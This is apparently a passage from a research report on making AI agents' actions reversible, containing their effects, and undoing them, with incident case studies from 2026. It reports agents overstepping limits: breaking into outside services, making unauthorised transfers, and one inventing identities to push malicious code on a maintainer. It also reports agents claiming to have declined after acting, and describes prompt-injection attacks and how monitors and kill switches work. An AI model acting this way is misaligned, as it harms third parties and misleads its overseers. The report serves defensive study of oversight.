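Calling an action reversible is more convincing if someone can name the action that would undo it. Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, looks for that second action before the agent proceeds. For each tool, a person records whether another tool reverses it exactly, reverses it under some condition, or compensates for it with some loss. Two other labels cover tools that use something up and tools that have effects outside the system. POLAR then works backwards through the agent's proposed calls and tries to assemble a sequence that would undo them.

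The sequence receives the score of its lowest-scoring step. In the approved plans, exact inverses scored 1, conditional ones 0.99, and compensation either 0.855 or 0.81. Tools with either of the last two labels score 0, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. If the hotel's agent proposes to reserve a room and email the guest, the reservation scores 1 because the agent can release the room, but the email scores 0, so POLAR blocks the plan. Using the minimum prevents harmless steps from raising the score of a plan that contains a dangerous one, but it also gives 200 compensable actions the same score as one.

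Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and business. For four of the six models, the airline score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest drop in a shop score was from 0.455 to 0.213. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately request.

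Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. Kang and colleagues also tested one model with a version of the system that allowed only actions with exact inverses. The airline had none, so this version blocked nearly every change, yet it scored 0.087 above its baseline, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The intervals around these figures overlap. Weak agents may make so many wrong booking changes that blocking nearly all changes helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task scores do not measure prevented harm and that they never ran the inverse sequences to see whether they worked.

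### Evidence for the labels

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers. Developers already attach hints to tools under the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. These hints can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or able to reach the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes, and the results differed from their own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

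The hints gave a stricter class than the draft labels for 85 of the 118 tools and a more lenient one for 33. Ten of those 33 were in R0 under the hints and R4 under the draft labels. No combination of hints corresponds to R2, so the two classifications differed for all 13 compensable tools. Using the hints instead of the draft labels would change whether an agent needs approval for 61 tools. These figures show that the hints omit information about recovery, but the figures are not error rates, because nobody has established that the draft labels are correct.

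The only human review gives reason to doubt many of the draft classifications. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148, and agreed with the draft classification for 75 of those.

| Draft class | Tools rated | Sufi agreed |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Sufi agreed with the classification of 58 of the 68 tools in the two extreme classes, but only 17 of the 80 in the middle three. The most worrying result is for R1, where Sufi thought 30 of the 31 tools belonged in a stricter class, because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

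This review is weak evidence about which labels are right. Sufi is one of the scheme's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 ratings he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion was wrong because the system overlooked an option that lets a search tool write a file. Some disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or could reverse it. But if the scheme's authors can reach such different answers, two hotels using the scheme independently probably would too.

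Waghmare and Sufi also tested their labels on 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Some runs contained an attack, in which new instructions were planted in the agent's data. They could identify the action responsible for 29 successful attacks. Their guard would have required approval for all 29, whereas a simpler rule that treated reading as safe and writing as risky would have caught 18.

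The guard caught all 11 extra cases because it treats web visits as a way for data to leak. An agent can disclose a guest's details by putting them into the web address it requests, even though fetching a page looks like reading. Once the agent has read any data, the guard therefore treats tools that can send data out as R4, unless the operator has approved the destination. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught 18 of the 29, the same as the simpler rule.

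The guard caught all 29 attacks, but by the rule of three it could still miss about 10% of similar attacks (3/29), even if the 29 were independent. They probably were not, and Waghmare and Sufi excluded another 18 successful attacks because they could not tell which action was responsible.

Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have made 1,904 approval requests, slightly more than the 1,895 under the simpler rule. Saving copies of files first would have removed only one of these. The replay also can't show whether people would have refused the harmful requests, since nobody received one.

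### Agents that notice too late

Labels would matter less if agents could tell when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single respect, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a contradiction between two records. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Choosing at random whether to act would pass at most 25% of the pairs.

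The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete, but only 59.1% of those they should decline. They were no more careful when a task involved changing something, correctly declining 58.5% of such tasks compared with 61.8% of those that asked only for information.

In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which it should have declined, the agent produced the forbidden result and then said that it had declined. Most of these runs involved changing something. Seven models would have left a traveller without a seat because they cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that the tool for verifying $500 transfers was missing, then made the transfers without authorisation.

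In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a problem and responding to it. Their agent, based on GPT-5.5, identified what made a task impossible or ambiguous in 54 of 64 cases, but responded fully correctly in only 26. A fully correct response also required the agent to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the right reason, so the other 28 cases were not all harmful.

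Chen and colleagues then kept the same model and searched for better instructions and control software around it. When they selected only for declining correctly, success on one set of impossible or ambiguous tasks rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. In a separate retail test, the same approach did not improve success on new impossible or ambiguous tasks, and success on new feasible tasks fell from 59.4% to 28.1%.

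In *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues divide tools by whether they change anything, not by whether the change can be reversed. Their results therefore don't show whether a model is more careful about deleting the only copy of a file than about renaming it. Another limit is that an automated system wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed. Each model also attempted each task only once, and all the models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

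### Why the setting matters

Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then tried to recover it. When they reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three browsers lost text from a more elaborate editor. The same command therefore left text anywhere from fully restorable to apparently lost, yet the draft labels put closing a tab in R3 in every case. The browser versions and testing methods differed, so these results are not a fair comparison of browsers.

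Similarly, the hotel can restore a cancelled booking from a saved copy, but perhaps not once its website has offered the room to someone else. Sending an email is harmless when the recipient is the hotel's own test account. Fetching a web page is usually safe until the agent has read guests' records. The same tool can therefore fall into different classes, depending on what the operator has saved, who sees the effects and what the agent has already done.

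Labelling tools is still useful because it takes little work and an auditor can check a list of labels more easily than thousands of separate judgements. Asking a model to judge every call would bring back the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues found. A sensible compromise is to give each tool the strictest class that its ordinary use could fall into, and to lower the class for a particular call only when the operator can show that the conditions for recovery hold. Waghmare and Sufi similarly want each claim of recovery to specify what would change, who could restore it, what they would need and when the procedure works.

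This compromise will produce unnecessary approval requests. Operators can reduce these by making more actions restorable, for instance by keeping cancelled rooms off the website for an hour. They can do much less to make messages to strangers restorable, so those messages should stay in the strict class even when the tool has a delete button.

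## Containing an agent's effects before errors are found

Operators can rarely recall a message an agent has sent to a stranger, but they can limit how many faulty messages it sends before anyone notices. Containment means limiting what an agent can reach, how fast it can act and how much it can change. Most of these limits work even if nobody can predict which actions will be mistakes.

### Expected harm before discovery

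A rough estimate of how many people an agent's errors will reach before anyone discovers them is

actions per minute × error rate × detection lag in minutes × people reached per error

Suppose a tour company's agent posts updates in travellers' group chats, each with 50 readers. It posts 100 messages a minute, 0.1% of them are wrong, and the company takes six hours to find out. By then the agent has posted 36,000 messages, including 36 wrong ones that reached 1,800 people.

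| Change | Wrong messages delivered | People reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 1,800 | |
| Cap of 10 messages a minute | 3.6 | 180 | 36,000 messages take 60 hours instead of 6 |
| One-hour hold on every message | 30 | 1,500 | All news arrives an hour late |
| 5 readers per message | 36 | 180 | The other 45 travellers hear later, or not at all |
| All three | 3 | 15 | All of the above |

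The figures for the hold assume that the company still discovers the problem six hours after the agent starts and then deletes the last hour's messages from the queue. Discovering the problem within 36 minutes would help as much as the cap without slowing the agent, but someone would have to pay for the checking.

A cap or a hold helps much less if the company relies on complaints. If it investigates only after 36 wrong messages have gone out, a slower agent takes 60 hours to send them, but they still reach 1,800 people. If it learns of errors only from readers, an hour's hold delays the first complaint by an hour without protecting anyone. Both measures need a check that happens before delivery or on a fixed schedule, such as an employee reading a sample of queued messages every half hour. Sending each message to fewer people doesn't reduce the expected harm if all 50 travellers need the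 news, because ten messages to five people each carry the same expected harm as one message to 50.

An agent with a low average error rate can also fail badly on rare occasions. If it works perfectly for 999 days and gets every message wrong on the thousandth, its error rate is still 0.1%, but it posts 36,000 wrong messages in six hours that day. The hotel's 200 false cancellations were this kind of error. A limit on the total is more useful here than a low average. If a person has to renew the agent's permission after every 500 messages, no more than 500 can go wrong before somebody has a reason to look.

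### Narrow permissions and isolated workspaces

The simplest form of containment is to withhold permissions the agent doesn't need. An agent that answers questions about departure times needs to read the timetable but not to issue refunds. The security foundation OWASP calls this "least agency", meaning that an agent should have to earn its autonomy and that operators should keep it within bounds. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) gives another reason for narrow permissions: an agent may base further actions on its first mistake. In that case the error rate rises after the first error, and the formula gives too low a figure.

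Operators often just tell an agent what not to do. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues that this is not containment, because a model processes its safety instructions in the same way as any hostile text it reads, which may override them. Fokou instead puts the model that proposes actions and the program that carries them out in separate processes, with an independent checker between them. To test this design, Fokou treated the model as already under an attacker's control by submitting 280 attacks directly to the checker. The default settings blocked 98.9% of them, with no false alarms.

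One researcher ran these tests on his own system. The design also assumes that the attacker cannot take control of the host computer in some other way, which may not hold for the most capable models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

Instructions seem to help with ordinary errors. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in one test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. A hundredfold reduction in the error rate would cut the tour company's 36 wrong messages to fewer than one, but it would not limit the damage from an error that still occurred.

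A sandbox is an isolated computer or copy of the data where the agent can work without affecting anyone, as long as the isolation holds. A person can inspect code or drafts there before releasing them. But the tour company has to send its messages eventually, and any connection that lets useful work out can also let errors out.

### Caps and holding periods

A cap of 20 messages an hour would have limited the hotel's false cancellations to 60 between nine and noon. A cap of ten refunds a day would have kept the money for the other 190 bookings in the hotel's account. With the same message cap, though, the agent would need ten hours to warn 200 guests if a storm really did close the hotel. A manager could lift the cap for that day, but then the protection would depend on her judgement at a busy moment.

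A cap also has to cover all of an operator's agents together. If 700 agents may each send 20 messages an hour, they can send 14,000 an hour between them without any agent exceeding its own limit.

Holding periods work best when operators set them according to each message's urgency. A receipt can wait an hour, but notice of a gate change can't. Software can do some of the checking during the hold, for example by alerting a receptionist when more than five cancellations are waiting. This would probably have caught the hotel's error, even if the software couldn't detect whether any single cancellation was false.

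### Human approval and approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve each message would be the most thorough check, if the person read them all. At ten seconds a message, the tour company would need 17 people reading without a break to keep up with its agent. Only one in every 1,000 messages they read would be wrong, and people who approve nearly everything tend to stop looking closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

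The best measurements come from outside AI. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of warnings in prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them. Many of those overrides were correct because the warnings were irrelevant, but a clinician who dismisses warnings all day may also dismiss one that matters.

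Errors are harder to spot when they are rare, even for people who are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the tour company's reviewers also missed 30%, about 11 of the 36 wrong messages would get through and reach some 540 people. This is only a rough estimate, because reading messages is a different task from searching images.

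Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related failure in AI development. Automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use too long. Anthropic had been creating tasks faster than it could vet them. The company doesn't say that its reviewers were tired, so this is evidence of mistaken dismissal, not of fatigue.

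Fokou objects that having to approve actions constantly removes the benefit of having an agent. The practical answer is to ask for approval rarely, but current classification methods make that difficult. The guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested would have produced about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, so an employee overseeing 100 runs a day would receive about 160. Grouping requests may help more than shortening the list of actions that require approval. A receptionist might approve 200 separate cancellations by reflex, but she would probably hesitate over a single request to cancel 200 bookings.

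### Automatic halts

An automatic halt shortens the time between noticing an error and stopping it. That time can be long. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, monitoring software detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and nobody stopped it by hand for about two and a half hours. At the tour company, where wrong messages reach five people a minute, the same delay would let them reach about 750 more people.

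OpenAI already had a rule that should have prevented this. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, the company said that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September, staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an ID number, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission before producing more output. After someone or something cancels the permission, output stops within 35 seconds, whatever the job's own code does. At the tour company's rate, errors would reach about three more people in those 35 seconds.

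The 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring program has decided to stop the job. OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 for staff to assess it, and in that hour the job would affect 300 people. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

If Control Room breaks down, all the research jobs lose permission to continue. This is sensible for research, where a lost hour costs money, but it would be a harder choice for the tour company, whose travellers might miss a real gate change.

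An agent can try other actions after one is blocked. After its own incidents, Anthropic introduced software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that the alert is the essential part, but only if the person really investigates.

### Three failures of containment in 2026

The September incident followed three failures that were more serious. All three occurred during cybersecurity tests in which evaluators had switched off some of the usual safeguards. They are better evidence of how long an organisation can take to notice what its own agents are doing than of how often the agents that customers use would fail.

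In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also got into an application that a customer was running on another cloud service, Modal. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents broke into five services in total, Hugging Face and four others that OpenAI did not name. An investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group, found that about 700 agents took part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

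The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July after reporting it to law enforcement. At that point it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in, and the company linked it to the breach a day later. It stopped the evaluation, and OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved.

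Part of this delay was avoidable. An OpenAI team had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled an earlier security problem on 5 July did not know what it meant. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, it had not applied the monitoring it used for other work to these evaluations. Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined events from 7 to 13 July, the only days OpenAI asked them to cover, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

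OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of one organisation's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour before the hosting registry automatically removed it.

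The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic had found them all by 24 July, so the longest went undetected for roughly three months. The company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. The error rate, six runs in 141,006 or about one in 23,500, was far lower than the tour company's, but it gave little protection while nobody was checking for errors.

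Anthropic also could not rely on its models to stop themselves. Only the newest of the three stopped after concluding that its target was real, and by then it had broken into a company's application. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning, and in a September follow-up it conceded that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe.

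The third failure happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, all with internet access because the testers wanted realistic conditions. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people. AISI found no evidence that any of its attempts caused lasting damage.

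These actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on the morning of the 28th, at most about three days after they began. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert and also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught the behaviour sooner.

The maintainer's refusal shows that human approval can work, at least when the reviewer has reason to be suspicious. But the maintainer had not agreed to be part of AISI's test. Hugging Face's security staff and the software registry were in the same position, and each limited the damage before the organisation running the agents acted. An evaluator that relies on such people shifts part of the burden of containment to third parties.

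### The pauses that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their internal training and testing after the July incidents. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted the work piece by piece. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

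Anthropic's pause was more selective. The company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and stopped using the riskier simulated settings for reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests and most of the training had resumed with new monitoring, though some high-risk settings remained closed. According to the LessWrong commentary, Anthropic's training pause was smaller than OpenAI's. That seems right, but the comparison is rough because neither announcement gives the amount of training that stopped.

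OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the September incident, which followed within weeks. The company then suspended training and other tool-using work for its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for weaknesses in the few services that still connected its research systems to the outside world, and they found weaknesses in almost every one. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access. This should protect outsiders for longer than a pause, which reduces the risk only while it lasts. However, a model trained offline gets no practice with the live websites and services it may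 later use.

It is harder to judge from outside how well the repairs work. METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article also says OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, compared with the five affected services known in August. Many of these incidents may have been minor, but OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and some of the organisations probably learned of an incident long after it happened.

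Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had announced a general halt by 24 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Anthropic had delayed one stage of training a new model and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. OpenAI was releasing new models again, though it said its safety requirements might delay others. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree on a capability limit that would apply until they could monitor their models better. No other company had agreed to this, so at the start of December each developer was still deciding for itself when to pause and resume.

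## Undoing what an agent has done

Even with a cap on its messages, the hotel's agent would have sent some false cancellations by noon, and somebody would have had to deal with them. Since at least the 1980s, database engineers have studied how to recover from a long job that goes wrong partway through, and researchers have recently adapted their methods to AI agents. These methods work best on files and settings that one person controls, and become much less reliable once colleagues, customers or other agents have built on what the agent did.

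### Sagas

A database usually treats a job as a single transaction, so either all its changes take effect or none do. To guarantee this, it may lock the records involved until the job ends. A lock of a few milliseconds does no harm during a bank transfer, but if a program takes an hour to book someone's holiday, other travellers should not have to wait that long to reserve a seat on the same flight.

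In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long job into short transactions that each take effect immediately. For each step *T*, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction *C*, a step prepared in advance to offset it. If the job fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

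If the holiday program books a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a program that opened a customer account and used it to book a room has to cancel the room before closing the account.

Garcia-Molina and Salem also explained why a compensating transaction should often not restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight has 50 reserved seats. The program reserves one, making 51, and then another customer reserves one, making 52. To compensate, the program should subtract one, leaving 51. If it restored the original 50, it would erase the other customer's reservation.

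The drawback of a saga is that other people can see an unfinished job and act on it. While the program briefly held the last seat, the airline may have turned away a traveller who then took the train. Cancelling the reservation frees the seat but does not undo her change of plans. *Sagas* was about databases, but *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) makes the same point about agents, that compensation does not necessarily reverse every external consequence.

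### From databases to agents

To write a saga, a programmer must know the steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the programmer can't write the whole sequence of compensating transactions beforehand, but can still pair each tool with another that offsets its effects.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, made an early case for building undo into the software that carries out an agent's actions. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code that will produce it, so the agent should act first and a person should then review the result and undo the action if it was wrong. Where undo isn't possible, the operator limits the potential damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

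The software can restore files or a database that it fully controls, but it can't do the same for a service like Gmail. Patil and colleagues suggest that it could save its own copy of an email before deleting the original. They would also group related actions and save the state at chosen points instead of after every step, because copies take up storage and computing time.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards makes sense for changes to files, but much less sense for messages. One of the undo examples in *GoEx* is deleting a message in the workplace chat service Slack, but a colleague may already have read it. Patil and colleagues also let the user decide how much damage is tolerable, which gives no say to other people affected. In their example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to a stranger at the wrong address.

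SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied sagas to groups of agents that plan together. It records each step outside the models' context, checks plans independently and compensates for completed steps if a later one fails. Its evidence came largely from worked examples, such as revising a family's Thanksgiving travel after a delayed flight. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on prompts to language models for some of these operations, since a model can make things up during recovery as easily as during the original task.

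STRATUS, also from 2025, repairs faults in cloud services. If an attempted repair makes the service worse, the system undoes it and tries another. Its developers reported a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two sets of repair problems. Cloud services suit this approach because much of the repair work is changing settings that software can change back.

The most detailed results concern coding agents. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and workspace files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and context and adds the note, so the agent starts again with some knowledge of its failed attempt.

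Zhuang and colleagues tested rewinding on 82 long engineering assignments. With GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 62.2% when the agent carried on to 87.8% when it could rewind. They also took 50 runs in which the agent had repeatedly failed and let it try again from the same state. It recovered in 30% of them with rewinding and 8% without.

They then removed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
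|---|---|
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

An agent that went back to an earlier context while its files stayed as they were did worse than one that never went back.

The 25.6-point improvement probably overstates what rewinding would add elsewhere. Zhuang and colleagues built the assignments themselves, and many include operations that the usual tools can't undo. On an existing set of coding tasks, the improvement was 4.4 points, from 78.7% to 83.1%. After each failed submission, the test software also reported the first requirement the agent had missed, whereas the hotel's agent got no feedback of that kind until noon.

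*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by having a model review the agent's progress at intervals, even if the agent hasn't noticed anything wrong. If the reviewer finds a fault, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. The system also separates general lessons from facts that were true only on the abandoned path. For example, an agent that unlocked a door before going back may remember where the key is but should not assume that the door is still unlocked. Average success rose by up to 6.57 percentage points.

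Neither system can undo actions outside the environment it controls. AgentRewind restores files in a workspace, but Zhuang and colleagues say it cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services. Their results are good evidence that undo helps an agent finish its work, but they don't show that it helps anyone the agent has written to.

### A dinner that changes date

An agent may have to undo work that was correct at the time. Suppose a user asks it to arrange a dinner for 40 guests on 12 June. The agent adds the dinner to a shared calendar, emails the guests, pays the venue a $500 deposit and publishes an announcement. The user then moves the dinner to 19 June.

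Zhai and colleagues propose an earliest-conflict rule for when an agent's instructions change. The agent looks for its earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and that it cannot reverse exactly. It undoes or offsets that action and everything after it, cuts its own context back to just before that action, and replans from there.

| Action | Class | What the agent does under the rule |
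|---|---|---|
| Adds the dinner to the calendar | Reversible | Leaves the entry in place, with the wrong date |
| Emails the guests | Compensable | Sends a correction |
| Pays the deposit | Compensable, for a $50 fee | Cancels the deposit and loses $50 |
| Publishes the announcement | Compensable | Publishes a correction |

The search identifies the email as the first conflict. It skips the calendar entry, which is also wrong, because the agent can reverse that action exactly, so the agent has to correct the date when it plans again. If the venue refuses any refund, the agent cannot recover the deposit, whatever the starting point.

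Zhai and colleagues prove that this rule picks the cheapest point to go back to, adding the cost of compensation to the cost of discarded work. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. A stretch of past work fits the new instructions exactly when every compensable or irreversible action in it does.
2. Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Going back further never reduces the amount of discarded work.

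The first assumption rules out every point after the conflicting action. Under the other two, no earlier point is better than the last one before the conflict, so that one is the best choice.

The first assumption fails if actions are acceptable separately but not together. For example, if the user cuts the budget to $600, a $500 deposit and a $300 order for flowers each fit within it but together exceed it. The second assumption fails if the venue refunds a whole package in full but charges for cancelling part of it, because going back further would then save money.

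A more practical difficulty is that the theorem compares only points in time. Suppose the venue would move the deposit to 19 June for free. The deposit would no longer conflict with the plan, but because the agent paid it after sending the emails, the rule would still make the agent cancel it and lose $50. An agent that corrected only the affected actions would keep the deposit. Zhai and colleagues' algorithm also compensates for actions in the order they happened, whereas a saga works backwards. The order hardly matters for the dinner, but it would matter when a program must cancel the room before closing the account.

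To test the rule, Zhai and colleagues ran an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 1,008 times on simulated tools. The tasks took 12 to 15 steps and involved planning events, arranging travel or publishing reports. Partway through each task, the user changed the instructions. The main averages were:

| Response to the change | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Earlier actions discarded | Undo actions | Text processed (thousands of tokens) |
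|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136.8 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116.6 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137.0 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110.0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the results showed no clear difference in quality when a language model judged them. The rule did not save computing, since the agent processed about 17% more text than after a restart. The number of undo actions probably matters more to the people affected. A restart needed over four times as many, and with real tools some of those would be confusing corrections to guests.

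The test hardly covers a case like the dinner, though. Each change contradicted the agent's first compensable action, and the agent had on average less than one action to discard, so the change usually seems to have come right after that action. In the run that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, the agent kept eight harmless steps and offset one. For the dinner, it would keep one of four steps, which is barely better than starting again. The rule saves a lot of work only if the agent does its research and drafting before it contacts anyone.

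### Other people's later work

In all these tests, nobody but the agent was changing the files or bookings. Waghmare and Sufi looked at what happens when a colleague makes a legitimate change after the agent's mistake and before anyone undoes it. They compared three ways of recovering a text file, each on four versions of the file:

| Method | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
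|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Three-way merge | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's | Left the file alone |

A three-way merge compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file. If the agent's edit and a colleague's are in separate places, the software can remove the agent's and keep the colleague's. If they overlap, the software cannot determine which words the colleague would want to keep, so a person has to decide.

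Databases can lose work in the same way. In one test, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its state before the agent acted, but also destroyed the colleague's row. A check that compared only the starting and final states would have reported a perfect recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi found a better method for single values. The software reverses a change only if the record still contains what the agent wrote, so it doesn't overwrite anyone's later change. The hotel could do the same with its bookings, returning a room to the original guest only if nobody has booked it since.

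The oddest failure involved Git, a tool that programmers use to track versions of their files. A common way to undo the latest saved version, called a commit, is to go back by one. In this case, a colleague had made another commit after the agent's mistake, so going back by one removed the colleague's commit from the main line of work and left the mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work could be recovered.

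These tests were small, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to examine particular weaknesses. The changes also came one after another, so nobody tested whether the safeguards would fail if a colleague saved a file after the software's check but before the restoration.

Compensation gets harder when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reserves a meeting room and another, seeing the reservation, invites a speaker. If the first agent then releases the room, the speaker still has an invitation to it. The first agent's compensating transactions don't include the invitation, because the second agent sent it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists rollback among six ways of intervening in an agent's work, but notes that rollback needs saga-style compensation and that interleaved agents complicate it. One company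 could keep a common log for all its agents and reverse their actions in a sensible order, but two companies would first have to agree on such a log, and each might be reluctant to let the other cancel its commitments.

### Payments made twice

An agent restored to a checkpoint may also repeat actions it has already taken. Suppose the dinner agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00 and pays the $500 deposit at 10:01. At 10:02 its software crashes, and an operator restores the checkpoint. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays the deposit again.

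Payment services often protect against duplicate payments by giving each request an identification number and refusing a second request with the same number. This protection fails if the restored agent writes a new request with a new number. That failure would be less likely in a saga, where an ordinary program would issue the same request again, than with a language model, which may word or arrange its second attempt differently.

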